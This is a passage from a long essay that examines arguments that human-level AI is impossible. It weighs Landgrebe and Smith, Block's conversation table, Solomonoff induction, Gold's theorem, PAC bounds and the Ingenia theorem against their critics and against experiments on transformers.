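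Landgrebe and Smith also describe each utterance as *erratic*, like the decay of a radioactive atom, and unrelated to the events before it. This can't be right in general, because a reply depends on the question it answers, and English text is highly predictable. If conversation were as random as radioactive decay, it would be easy to imitate with random remarks.

In 2019 Landgrebe and Smith wrote that nothing close to an imitation of human dialogue existed, and that there could never be enough data to train a machine to converse convincingly. Language models now converse about almost any subject, so this prediction has failed. The anonymous reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) made this objection to the first edition of their book. Landgrebe and Smith now treat language models as partial models of language, and maintain that nobody can model all of human cognition.

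#### Whether a partial model is enough

William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, doubts that a complete model is necessary. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the reliability that a mathematical proof could provide. Rapaport argues that human drivers don't have it either, and that a car that had fewer serious accidents than people would be good enough. Human intelligence covers a range, and an AI system only has to fall within it. He adds that every model has to leave things out, because a mind that tried to take account of everything could never act.

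Rapaport also distinguishes between what is mathematically impossible and what cannot be done with known mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith claim the kind of impossibility that has been proved for the halting problem, but they have no proof. They show only that no *known* type of mathematics fully models complex systems. They cite eminent physicists who thought that no new mathematics would change this, but that is an appeal to authority. Rapaport compares them to someone who proves that no ladder could reach the moon and overlooks rockets.

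The philosopher Jonathan Simon asks what it means to say that people cope with complex systems. People don't predict hurricanes by intuition. They use computer models, which are imperfect but still the best tools available. So either rough approximations are enough for coping, in which case a machine can use them too, or they aren't, in which case people don't cope either.

Simon also distinguishes copying a particular system from building another of the same type. Nobody can predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but meteorologists can simulate realistic hurricanes. Similarly, it might be impossible to copy one person's brain accurately enough to predict what that person will say next Tuesday, but still possible to build something with human-level intelligence. This also answers the 2026 essay's point that an exact simulation of a brain would reproduce only one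 path through an unpredictable world, since a person's life is also only one path.

Landgrebe and Smith could make the weaker claim that intelligence needs a complex system, though not necessarily a copy of a human one. Simon replies that digital systems can be complex in their sense. While a neural network is training, for instance, its parameters keep changing, and their final values depend on their starting values. He admits that nobody has yet shown that a machine of the right type is possible, but objects that Landgrebe and Smith haven't shown that it is impossible.

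### A table of every conversation

There is a much simpler way to prove that human conversation is computable, without using any facts about the brain. The philosopher Ned Block described it in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed it in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011).

Suppose two people exchange typed messages for an hour. Allow them 60,000 characters, which is more than a fast typist could produce in that time, and an alphabet of 100 symbols. The number of possible transcripts of exactly that length is

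$$100^{60{,}000}=10^{120{,}000},$$

and including all the shorter ones adds only about 1%. Now imagine a table with a row for every possible unfinished transcript. Each row contains a reply that some particular person might give at that point. The table is finite, so a Turing machine can store it, and a very simple program can find the right row and print the reply. That program would converse for an hour as well as the person could.

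The same reasoning applies to speech. The capacity worked out earlier for a moderately noisy sound signal was 133,000 bits per second, or about $4.8\times10^8$ bits in an hour. There are therefore at most about $10^{144{,}000{,}000}$ distinguishable hours of sound, which is a larger number but still finite.

The argument works because every function with finitely many possible inputs is computable. No program solves the halting problem for all programs, but a list of a million yes-or-no answers solves it for the first million, even if nobody knows all the answers. So even if Penrose were right and people had uncomputable insight, the table would still exist for any conversation of limited length.

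The philosopher David Boyer raised a version of this objection against Lucas in 1983. He pointed out that any human mind produces only a finite output, which someone could program into a machine. Lucas answered that the issue is what a living person *could* still do, not what they will have done by the end. This reply is fair for an ideal mind with unlimited time. But a real person has only finitely many distinguishable physical states, if the arguments from noise and the Bekenstein bound are right. A table that gives the probabilities of the next state and the next action, for every state and every input, would then cover a conversation of any length.

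This proves computability almost trivially, so it can't show much. Nobody could build the table, because the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. Even without the gibberish, the table would have to cover about $2^{60{,}000}$, or $10^{18{,}000}$, plausible English transcripts, assuming one bit per character. The program also couldn't run at a useful speed, because the table would be so large that a signal from most of its rows would take far longer than the age of the universe to arrive.

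Aaronson concludes that the interesting question is about efficiency. Once a sceptic grants that some program could hold the conversation, they have to argue that every such program is too large or too slow. A program small enough to build can't store each case separately, so it has to exploit regularities that many conversations share.

The argument also does not cover where the replies come from. At four characters per token, the 15.5 trillion tokens used to train Kimi K2 amount to about a billion transcripts of 60,000 characters. Copying them into the table would leave nearly all of it blank, and the table cannot fill a blank row from the others. So a learner that stored only what it had seen would fail at almost every new conversation.

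Block himself wanted to show that sensible replies don't prove intelligence. He thought the machine would have no more intelligence than a toaster, since all the thinking went into choosing the entries. Many people share this intuition, but it is about how the table produces its replies, so it doesn't carry over to a compact program, which would have to work out replies that nobody had stored.

So neither critics nor their opponents gain much by arguing over whether human conversation is computable. Proving that it is computable shows only that a suitable program exists among all possible programs. Landgrebe and Smith can accept this and still deny that anyone will find it. Iris van Rooij and colleagues can accept it too, since their "Ingenia theorem" is about the difficulty of finding such a program from data. Whether training can find a program that is small and fast enough to use depends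 on how much a learner can infer about missing cases from a finite set of examples.

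## How finite data can settle an unlimited number of cases

In its simplest form, premise 4 is that finite data support only finitely many cases. This is true of the conversation table, which gives no answer where a row is blank. But a finite object can also be a rule. A program that prints the digits of π fits on a page, yet it determines every digit. The procedure for adding in columns is about as short and gives the sum of any two whole numbers. A learner that recovers such a rule from a finite set of examples can handle cases that no example covered.

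Recovering the rule is the hard part. *My Mis Adventures With Algorithmic Machine Learning* points out that statistical compression software, which looks for repeated stretches, can hardly shorten the digits of π. A learner that looked only for repetition would have to store every digit. If a learner instead considers all possible programs, far too many of them fit the digits it has seen.

### Many rules fit the same numbers

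Suppose a sequence begins 2, 4, 6. The obvious rule is $2n$, which makes the next number 8. But the rule

$$2n+c\,(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)$$

also gives 2, 4, 6, whatever the value of $c$, because the extra term is zero when $n$ is 1, 2 or 3. At $n=4$ it gives $8+6c$, so $c=1$ makes the next number 14, and a suitable $c$ will produce any other number. Further examples don't remove the problem, since each one only requires another factor in the extra term. Infinitely many rules fit any finite sample, and the sample can't choose between them. Philosophers call this *underdetermination*.

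People face the same difficulty. Each person has seen only finitely many sums, and infinitely many rules fit those sums but differ from addition on others. Yet nearly everyone continues 2, 4, 6 with 8, so they must favour some rules over others before seeing the data. Bayesians call this preference a *prior*, and part of it may come from the genome. A neural network has no explicit prior, but its inductive bias plays a similar role.

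### How a prior chooses

Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data. The learner multiplies each rule's prior probability by its *likelihood*, the probability the rule assigns to the observed data. The learner then divides each product by the sum of all the products to get the *posterior*, the probability of each rule given the data.

Suppose a machine prints whole numbers from 1 to 100, and a learner considers three rules. The machine may pick at random from the ten multiples of ten, from the 50 even numbers, or from all 100 numbers, with repeats allowed. The learner thinks the narrowest rule is the least likely and gives it a prior probability of 10%. The machine then prints 40, 70, 10, 100 and 60.

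| Rule | Prior | Likelihood of each number | Posterior after one | After two | After five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiples of ten | 10% | 1/10 | 43.5% | 82.6% | 99.87% |
| Even numbers | 40% | 1/50 | 34.8% | 13.2% | 0.13% |
| All numbers | 50% | 1/100 | 21.7% | 4.1% | 0.005% |

After the first number, for example, the three products are 0.010, 0.008 and 0.005. They add up to 0.023, and $0.010/0.023$ is 43.5%. The learner squares the likelihoods for two numbers and raises them to the fifth power for five.

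The five numbers fit the broader rules too, but those rules end up less probable than "multiples of ten" because they spread their probability over numbers that never appear. If the machine were picking from all 100 numbers, the chance of five multiples of ten in a row would be one in 100,000. After five numbers, the learner is almost sure that every number the machine will ever print is a multiple of ten.

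The data could do this only because the three rules gave them different probabilities. Consider a fourth rule, on which the machine picks multiples of ten five times and odd numbers from then on. It gives the five observed numbers the same probability as the first rule does. If the learner began by thinking the fourth rule a thousand times less likely than the first, it is still a thousand times less likely after five numbers. Only a sixth number could separate them, and even then a fifth rule that changes after six numbers would fit as well as the first. A rule with a prior probability of zero stays at zero, however well it fits.

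A critic may object that the prior already contains the answer. The prior does contribute information, but it doesn't have to favour the right rule, which had the lowest prior in this example. Data can overcome the handicap of a low prior, which for a prior of 10% is $\log_2 10\approx 3.3$ bits.

### Gold's theorem

Cognitive scientists have argued for decades about how children learn a language from a limited number of sentences when adults seldom tell them which sentences are wrong. In *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), E. Mark Gold treated a language as a set of sentences. A learner hears one sentence at a time and names a language after each. Every sentence of the true language turns up eventually, and no others do. The learner succeeds if at some point it names the right language and never changes its answer, even if it doesn't know that it has succeeded.

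Gold proved that no learner can succeed for every language in a class that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite one. Suppose a learner can identify every finite language, and a teacher presents the infinite language whose sentences are "a", "aa", "aaa" and so on. The teacher repeats "a" until the learner names the language that contains only "a". The learner must eventually do this, because "a" repeated forever is a legitimate presentation of that language. The teacher then alternates "a" and "aa" until the learner names the language with just those two sentences, then adds "aaa", and continues in the same way. Every sentence of the infinite language eventually appears, so this is a legitimate presentation of it. But the learner changes its answer infinitely often and never settles on the infinite language.

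Johnson (2004) describes how people use Gold's theorem to argue that children must be born with knowledge specific to language, although scholars disagree about what the theorem shows. It proves that no learner can succeed with every conceivable language under every conceivable presentation, but it gives no reason to think that a child or a machine with a suitable prior will fail on the languages people speak. Gold's teacher is also very unlike a parent, since it chooses each sentence in response to the learner's guesses and delays any that would correct them.

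### What changes when sentences have probabilities

If some sentences are more common than others, a learner can draw conclusions from what it doesn't hear. *'Ideal learning' of natural language* (Chater and Vitányi, 2007) gives the example of a child who hears "went" many times and never "goed". If "goed" made up even 1% of the past tenses of "go", the chance of not hearing it in 1,000 past-tense uses would be about one in 23,000. The child can therefore conclude, without being told, that "goed" is not English. Under Gold's rules this inference is unsafe, because the teacher might hold "goed" back until the learner has heard "went" a billion times.

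A probabilistic criterion of success is also easier to meet than Gold's, which requires the learner to get every sentence right, including sentences nobody will ever say. Chater and Vitányi point out that two native speakers probably disagree about infinitely many sentences, since one small difference in a rule affects every sentence that uses it. They count a learner as successful if it agrees with its teachers about the sentences people are likely to produce, even if it disagrees with them about a sentence ten billion words long.

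James Horning obtained an early positive result of this kind in 1969 for grammars that give each sentence a probability. He assumed that each sentence is drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Real language doesn't fit that assumption. Chater and Vitányi observe that even the articles in an academic journal depend on earlier articles, and they avoid the assumption by using a predictor that Ray Solomonoff invented in the 1960s.

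### Solomonoff's predictor

Chater and Vitányi explain the idea with a variant of the monkey at a typewriter. A monkey that hits keys at random is no more likely to type a sonnet than any other string of the same length. But if the monkey types computer programs instead, a string that a short program can produce becomes far more likely than one that needs a long program, because the monkey has to hit fewer keys correctly.

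Solomonoff's prior is the probability that the monkey's computer prints a given string. If a program $p$ has a length of $\ell(p)$ bits, random typing produces it with probability $2^{-\ell(p)}$. The prior probability of an output that begins with $x$ is therefore

$$\lambda(x)=\sum_{p}2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where the sum covers every program whose output begins with $x$, leaving out programs that merely extend another one in the sum. To predict the next symbol, the learner divides: the probability of a 0 after $x$ is $\lambda(x0)/\lambda(x)$. This amounts to consulting every program that fits the data so far and giving the shorter ones more weight.

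Suppose the sequence comes from a source $\mu$, a program that may toss coins as it runs, and let $K(\mu)$ be the length of the shortest description of that program. At each step, compare the probability that $\lambda$ gives to a 0 with the true probability, and square the difference. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that for a binary sequence the expected total of these squared errors, over the whole endless sequence, is at most

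$$\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu).$$

The proof starts with the monkey, which can produce $x$ by typing the $K(\mu)$ bits that describe the source and then supplying the coin tosses. So $\lambda(x)$ is at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$ times the true probability of $x$. $K(\mu)$ is the handicap of the true source, just as 3.3 bits was the handicap of the multiples of ten. Someone who records the sequence using $\lambda$ instead of the true probabilities therefore wastes at most $K(\mu)$ bits in total, however long the sequence gets. The expected total waste is the sum of the expected waste at each symbol, and the squared error at a symbol is never more than $(\ln 2)/2$ times the waste there, so the expected squared errors add up to at most $K(\mu)(\ln 2)/2$.

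For a source that someone can describe in 1,000 bits, the bound is $0.3466\times1{,}000\approx347$. A prediction that is off by 0.1 has a squared error of 0.01, so the predictor can expect to be off by that much at most about 34,700 times in an endless sequence. (*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a bound twice as large because it adds up the errors for both symbols.)

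For sequences without any randomness, *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* shows that the number of mistakes is of the order of $K(\mu)$. Suppose the shortest program for the binary digits of π has 1,000 bits, and the learner always guesses the digit that $\lambda$ considers more probable. Each wrong guess means that $\lambda$ gave the true digit a probability of at most 1/2, which wastes at least one bit. The total waste is at most 1,000 bits, so the learner makes at most 1,000 mistakes and gets the infinitely many other digits right, though it never knows which mistake was the last.

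The bound doesn't require independent samples or an unchanging source. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour keeps changing and so offers no fixed distribution to sample from. But a source that changes according to a rule is still a single source with a somewhat longer program, so the bound still applies. Pure chance isn't a problem either, since a few lines of code can describe a coin toss. Only changes that are neither random nor rule-governed weaken the bound, because each one makes the program longer.

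### What the bound leaves open

No program can calculate $\lambda$ exactly, because it would have to determine which programs ever produce a given output, and that would require solving the halting problem. A computer can approach the value from below but can't calculate how close it is. Chater and Vitányi acknowledge that presumably no brain can do what their ideal learner does. Their result shows that the data contain enough information, but not whether a child or a machine could extract it.

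The value of $K(\mu)$ also depends on the choice of programming language. Chater and Vitányi estimate that the difference between simple ways of writing grammars is hundreds or perhaps thousands of bits. A contrived enough language could add a million bits, which would raise the bound by about 347,000. The bound would still be finite, but a learner with a bad prior may need far more data before its predictions are good.

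The source must also be computable. Chater and Vitányi call this an unverifiable conjecture about language. The conversation table makes the assumption safe for conversations of limited length, but the table is so large that a bound based on it would be useless. A useful bound is possible only if the sources of human language have much shorter descriptions.

Nobody knows how short a description of the source of human text could be. If 10 billion bits were enough, an ideal learner's total squared error would be at most about 3.5 billion. Kimi K2's training text is roughly $3\times10^{14}$ binary digits at 20 bits per token, so the average squared error per digit would be at most about 0.00001, and predictions would typically be off by no more than about a third of a percentage point. This is only an illustration, but it shows that a dataset can be large compared with the description of its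 source even when the source can produce unlimited text.

Solomonoff's guarantee covers only the sequence the learner is observing. It weights each error by how often the source produces the situation in which the error occurs, so a learner can be badly wrong about situations that never arise. A guarantee about text therefore extends to riding a bicycle only to the extent that predicting the text requires knowing about bicycles.

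Any real predictor only approximates the ideal one, and *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) shows how much error this can add. Suppose a predictor's expected total penalty is within $\eta$ bits of the ideal. Averaged over sources according to their prior probability, the extra squared error is at most $(\ln 2)\,\eta$, but for one particular source it can be on the order of $\eta\,2^{K(\mu)}$. If $\eta$ is 0.01, the average is below 0.007, while the extra error for a source that takes 20 bits to describe can reach the order of 10,000. This can happen because a predictor may go wrong after an opening that one source always produces but that is so improbable overall that the failure barely affects the average.

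This gives critics a precise version of a common complaint, that AI systems do well on average but fail in unusual situations. It also suggests a partial remedy. Li and Teng show that if developers give a rare family of tasks a larger share of the training data, the guarantee depends on that share rather than on how rare the tasks were originally. But developers have to know which rare tasks matter, which is the difficulty Roli and colleagues raised about affordances.

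### How close trained networks come

Most language models are *transformers*, networks that combine information from all the earlier tokens when they predict the next one. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) stresses that Solomonoff's guarantee doesn't automatically extend to transformers, and that they have no general mathematical equivalence to his predictor. Still, there is a reason to expect some resemblance. If every training sequence comes from a new source, drawn at random from some family, the predictor with the lowest average penalty is the Bayesian one that uses that family and its prior. Training lowers the penalty, so it should push a network towards that predictor.

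Several groups have checked this on artificial tasks with exactly calculable Bayesian answers. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) chose tasks with too many possible rules for a network to memorise. Small transformers matched the exact posteriors with errors of 0.0001 to 0.001 bits. Plain feed-forward networks of similar capacity had errors orders of magnitude larger, so the network's design matters as well as the data.

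Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, tested whether a transformer can also infer what kind of rule it is seeing. Each rule paired every number in a set of 16 with a number from the same set. In half the sequences, the rule was a constant shift, which adds the same amount to every number and wraps round after the last one, so there are only 16 such rules. In the rest, it was any one-to-one pairing, of which there are about $2\times10^{13}$. A single pair fits both kinds equally well, so the Bayesian probability of a constant shift stays at 50%. It rises to 93.8% after two pairs that fit a constant shift, 99.5% after three and 99.997% after five. A transformer with 2.8 million parameters tracked these probabilities with an average error of four percentage points, and larger ones came closer to the Bayesian predictions.

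*Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) comes closer to the question about unseen cases. Transformers read sequences of up to 64 different symbols in which each symbol influenced the next. In one family of sources, all the symbols shared a general tendency to lead to certain others. When a symbol appeared for the first time, the network had not yet seen what followed it, but it could make a prediction from what had followed other symbols. The largest models did this almost as well as the Bayesian predictor, within 0.015 bits. In a family where the symbols shared no such tendency, the network guessed almost uniformly, as it should.

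In the same experiments, Feder and Urbanke also tested networks outside their training family. They took networks that had learned to read each symbol as a pair of independent parts and shuffled the labels so that this was no longer true. The Bayesian predictor for the old family can never recover from such a change. In one setting, its theoretical lasting penalty was 2.237 bits per symbol, and the network's penalty after 1,024 symbols was 2.309. A long prompt therefore doesn't correct a model whose prior excludes the truth. These networks had at most 26 million parameters and learned from artificial sources, so the agreement may not carry over to large language models. Feder and Urbanke also caution that matching the Bayesian loss doesn't prove that a network calculates a posterior.

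The evidence on whether general-purpose language models follow Bayes' rule is mixed. A Bayesian predictor's beliefs should not drift on average when it updates on data it has generated itself. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports that language models failed this test in experiments from 2024. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models came closer to following Bayes' rule. Dalal and colleagues found that leading commercial models were roughly Bayesian on their tasks, but by a rough measurement the models' errors were about 55 times those of the researchers' small specialised network.

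Models update on evidence much more accurately when they can reason in writing. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave models a prior over eight invented classes of protein, a description of how measurements depend on the class, and the results of up to six experiments. Without written reasoning, models ended up giving the right class a probability more than 30 percentage points below the exact Bayesian value. With reasoning, recent models came close to the exact posterior, and their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic slips. On a harder version with no exact formula, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly without code but matched the Bayesian reference when it could run code. These results show that models can apply Bayes' rule to a prior they are given, but they are little evidence of how good the prior absorbed in training is.

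### Facts that hold without exception

Walid Saba argues in *Communications of the ACM* that some knowledge cannot be learned from data. He distinguishes knowing how to do something, such as play the guitar, from knowing that something is true, such as that if A is larger than B and B is larger than C, then A is larger than C. Skills vary from person to person, he says, but everyone who knows such a fact knows it with the same certainty. He reasons that people could learn these facts from experience only if they all had the same experiences, which would mean having every possible experience. He adds that, in learning theory, zero error requires infinitely many examples. He concludes that people must discover or deduce universal facts, or have them built in.

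However, different experiences can lead to the same rule. Two learners who watch the number machine on different days will see different multiples of ten but reach the same conclusion. Finitely many examples are also sometimes enough to eliminate error. A learner who knows that a rule adds a fixed amount to every number can work out the amount from one example and make no mistakes after that. In the π example, the ideal learner makes at most 1,000 mistakes, whereas Saba's argument implies that the mistakes would continue forever.

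Saba is right that no finite number of observations makes a universal law certain. But a learner can be right about a law without being certain of it, and observation doesn't justify certainty for people either. One of Saba's examples of a fact, that water boils at 100 degrees Celsius, is false on a high mountain. For mathematical facts, people get certainty from finite proofs, which a program can check. Saba also says that people learn many facts by being told them. A language model's training text also includes many facts, among them that "larger than" is transitive.

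His suggestion that evolution has written a basic understanding of physics into human DNA makes the disagreement smaller than it looks. Such knowledge would be a finite prior, since the genome is finite. If a finite prior plus finite experience is enough for a child, infinite experience isn't necessary. The remaining question is whether a machine can get an equally useful prior from its design and training data.

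Saba thinks neural networks can't settle an unlimited number of cases from finite data, because rules like transitivity apply to any objects and so require symbols that can stand for anything. Dalal and colleagues found evidence for and against this. In one task, the rule was that if $x$ leads to $y$, then $y$ leads back to $x$. They gave the symbols new, arbitrary meanings in every sequence, so a small transformer couldn't succeed by remembering particular symbols. It still came within about 0.01 bits of the Bayesian answer, which suggests it had learned the rule in a form that applies to any symbol.

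The same procedure failed on adding a fixed amount. When the symbols changed in every sequence and a key at the start gave their order, the network's average error was 1.28 bits. A network with over 100 times as many parameters did hardly better, and in a separate run, more than three times the usual amount of training did not help. Yet transformers learned to read the key perfectly when that was their only task, and they learned the arithmetic when the symbols kept their meanings. The sequences contained all the information the network needed, but it never learned to combine the two skills.

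## When learning from data would take too many examples or too much computation

The transformers that could read the key and do the arithmetic never learned to combine the two, even though their training sequences contained all the information they needed. Critics can generalise from failures like this to a stronger form of premise 4. They can accept that some program would behave as a person does, and even that the right data would single it out, but deny that anyone could find it with feasible amounts of data and computation.

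### How many examples are enough

The standard framework for this question is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The learner receives random examples with the right answers and has to produce a rule that is nearly always right about new examples from the same source. It is allowed to fail occasionally, because the examples it receives may happen to be unrepresentative.

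Suppose the learner considers a finite set $H$ of hypotheses, one of which is perfect, and picks any hypothesis that fits all $m$ examples. Call a hypothesis bad if it is wrong in more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases. A bad hypothesis gets one random example right with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, and gets all $m$ right with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most $|H|$ bad hypotheses, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. To keep that chance below $\delta$, it is enough to have

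$$m\ \ge\ \frac1\varepsilon\left(\ln|H|+\ln\frac1\delta\right).$$

If 1,000 bits are enough to describe each hypothesis, there are at most $2^{1000}$ of them, and $\ln|H|\approx693$. For an error of 1% and a 1% risk of failure, $\ln(1/\delta)\approx4.6$, so the learner needs about $100\times697.8$, or 70,000 examples. Cutting the risk of failure to one in a million takes only about 920 more examples.

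The number of examples grows in proportion to the length of the description. A million bits would need about 69 million examples, and 10 billion bits about 690 billion. Kimi K2's training text has over 20 times as many tokens as the larger figure, but the bound requires independent examples, and the tokens of a text are not independent. The bound also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, and it does not provide a way to find a hypothesis that fits. A computer testing a billion billion hypotheses every second since the Big Bang would have tried about $10^{35}$ of the $10^{301}$ hypotheses.

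### Why there is no free lunch, and when that matters

The bound is useless if the learner has to consider every possible rule. There are $2^{100}$ different inputs of 100 bits, or about $1.3\times10^{30}$, and $2^{2^{100}}$ possible rules for answering yes or no to each. The formula requires about $9\times10^{31}$ examples, many more than there are inputs. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* claims that the data needed would grow exponentially, which is true for a learner without any prior.

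In a related result, the *no-free-lunch theorem*, David Wolpert proved in 1996 that no learner does better than any other on cases it hasn't seen, averaged over all possible rules. Suppose there are only eight yes-or-no questions, and a learner has seen the answers to six. The answers to the other two could be any of four pairs: yes and yes, yes and no, no and yes, or no and no. Whatever the learner guesses, it gets an average of one question right across the four pairs. The same reasoning applies to any number of questions.

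If the rule behind human behaviour were picked at random from all possible rules, no dataset would help predict a new case. But then people couldn't learn from experience either, since the theorem applies to every learner. The theorem's average gives equal weight to every rule, and nearly all rules are as patternless as coin tosses. Among the rules for 100-bit inputs, fewer than one in $2^{10^{30}}$ has a description shorter than a million bits. A learner that favours structured rules does worse than chance on some of the patternless ones, but this matters very little in a world where those rules are rare.

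Even a short rule can be hard to find, though. Suppose each example is a string of 1,000 random bits, and the answer is 1 if the number of 1s in a secret set of positions is odd, and 0 otherwise. A thousand bits describe the secret, one for each position, so 70,000 examples are easily enough to identify it. But a learner that improves its guess little by little makes no progress. A guess with one position wrong gives the right answer only half the time, and so does a guess with hundreds wrong, so the learner can't tell when it is getting closer. *The subset parity learning problem much more than you wanted* discusses a theorem that such a learner's chance of exceeding 51% accuracy is exponentially small in the length of the string. Algebra works much better, because each example gives an equation about which positions count, and a little over a thousand equations are usually enough to identify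 them.

Language seems easier to learn gradually. A network that has learned half of English grammar predicts English better than one that has learned none, so training can proceed by small improvements. It is harder to say whether all human thinking is like this.

### The Ingenia theorem

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) makes the most formal case for the stronger premise. The paper grants that cognition is a form of computation but argues that nobody could reproduce it by machine learning in practice.

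They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can sample from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of situations paired with things that people might do in them. The samples are free of errors and bias. Ingenia may use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet, and a suitable program certainly exists. The task, which they call *AI-by-Learning*, is to find a program, no longer than a given limit of $K$ bits, that satisfies

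$$\text{success rate}\ \ge\ \frac{\text{number of human-like behaviours}}{\text{number of possible behaviours}}+\varepsilon(n).$$

The success rate is the program's chance of doing something that a person might do in a randomly drawn situation, and $n$ is the largest number of bits needed to describe a situation. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and ten of them would be human-like, random choice succeeds 1% of the time. Ingenia's program only has to beat random choice by the margin $\varepsilon(n)$, which may shrink as situations get more complex, though no faster than $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$. Ingenia doesn't have to produce such a program every time, and the probability of producing one may shrink within the same kind of limit.

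The theorem is that AI-by-Learning is intractable, meaning that no method can do it in a time that grows only as a fixed power of $n$. The proof uses an existing problem called *Perfect-vs-Chance*, in which a solver is given a source of random examples, each a string of $n$ bits with a yes-or-no answer. The solver must tell whether some efficient program of at most $k$ bits gets every answer right or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss, and is promised that one of the two is true.

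Suppose Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. Anyone could then apply it to Perfect-vs-Chance by treating the strings as situations, the answers as behaviours and $k$ as the size limit. They would run the method on some examples, test the resulting program on fresh ones, repeat this many times and keep the best program. If a perfect program exists, the method will almost certainly produce a program that beats chance. If none exists, no program it produces can beat chance by more than a negligible amount. So a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly.

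But Hirahara, in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022), proved that telling these two cases apart is *NP-hard*. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". For example, a school timetable without clashes may be hard to find but is easy to check. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in this class. Hirahara's proof uses randomness, so to conclude that no fast algorithm can tell the two cases apart, we must assume that no fast algorithm, even one that makes random choices, can solve every problem in NP. This assumption, written NP ⊄ BPP, is widely believed but unproven.

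Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built within the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", and that human-level AI is not inevitable. They apply the result to single capacities such as language and reasoning, because each has to work in an unlimited range of situations. They also rule out building a mind piece by piece, because putting the pieces together would then be intractable. To the objection that some systems already seem human-like, they reply that rigorous tests expose the difference, and that AI will be "wrong in exponentially many situations" however much it improves.

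This reply goes further than the theorem could support. Intractability describes how the resources needed grow as $n$ increases, and sets no limit at any particular $n$. The standard of beating random choice is also extremely low. Hardly any random string of 100 characters is a sensible reply to anything, so a chatbot that replied sensibly once in a hundred attempts would beat random choice by a wide margin. If learned systems couldn't do better than random choice, they would produce gibberish.

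### Guerzhoy's objections

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof's central flaw is using $\mathcal{D}$ for two different things. In the description of Ingenia's task, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, it is any distribution that a program can sample efficiently, because the method has to work on whatever source of examples Perfect-vs-Chance supplies. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn from every such source, but not that human behaviour is one of the hard ones.

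Guerzhoy illustrates this with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. If photographs replace situations and labels replace behaviours, the proof works unchanged, so it would show that no program can learn to label the photographs, yet neural networks have learned to do so. The proof would also rule out learning the trivial task of telling whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale. Similarly, the timetable problem is NP-hard in general, but that doesn't mean any particular school will have trouble with it.

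To repair the proof, someone would have to define the "human-like" distribution mathematically and show that learning is hard for it, not just for an arbitrary one. Guerzhoy points out that a record of people's chess moves follows the rules of chess, and that natural images have their own structure.

A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias. Convolutional networks, whose design suits images, learn from photographs far more easily than a blind search through all possible rules would. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody may ever find a bias that suits human behaviour as well as convolution suits images, but says that no one has proved this impossible. The Ingenia theorem covers every method, whatever its bias, but it concerns only each method's worst result over all sources.

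A defender might say that people can carry out any algorithm, so the hard cases must occur somewhere in human behaviour. For example, someone with a pencil and a secret key can encrypt a message, and no learner could predict the result without the key. Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads. If they use paper, the data can include their intermediate steps, which may make learning easier, and the problem becomes artificial if those steps are left out. No human observer could predict the encrypted message either, so failing to predict it wouldn't make a machine less human-like.

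Another possible weakness is that Hirahara's proof needs the limit $K$ to be tight. In the cases with a perfect program, the hidden rule has the same odd-or-even form as the secret set of positions, and Hirahara remarks that algebra easily finds a rule that fits the data. It is hard to tell whether some much shorter program would do as well. A learner allowed one bit for each position of the input, plus a little overhead, could learn those rules quickly. Developers allow far more, since a language model's parameters usually take up many more bits than its prompt. Other results show that some efficient programs are hard to learn even without a tight limit, but they rest on cryptographic assumptions and also concern specially constructed sources.

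Van Rooij and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply, although *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published their theorem, published the critique in 2026. Guerzhoy says that they consider the restriction to sources that a program can sample efficiently important. That restriction excludes some distributions but still allows many that have nothing to do with people. A better defence could be drawn from their paper, which is that human capacities are general and work in endlessly many situations, so no convenient structure covers them all. But a capacity can apply to endlessly many cases and still have structure, as addition does.

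As Guerzhoy says, none of this proves that human-like AI is learnable. Whether it is learnable depends on the distribution of the data. Without relying on unproven assumptions, Hirahara and Nanashima have characterised the sources for which efficient inference is possible, in terms of how well a program can compress a sequence as it arrives. Settling the question for people this way would require a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has.

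### The argument from evolution

Physical processes have already produced creatures that talk. In the 2026 taxonomy of sceptical arguments, Guerzhoy uses this fact against anyone who thinks both that the mind is physical and that producing human-level language is intractable. If producing such language is intractable on the usual assumption that P ≠ NP (roughly, that some problems with easily checked answers have no fast solution), then either that assumption is false or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. The second option isn't contradictory, since only creatures on a planet where it happened could wonder about it, however rare such planets are. But Guerzhoy thinks it is more reasonable to doubt that P ≠ NP than to believe in such a fluke.

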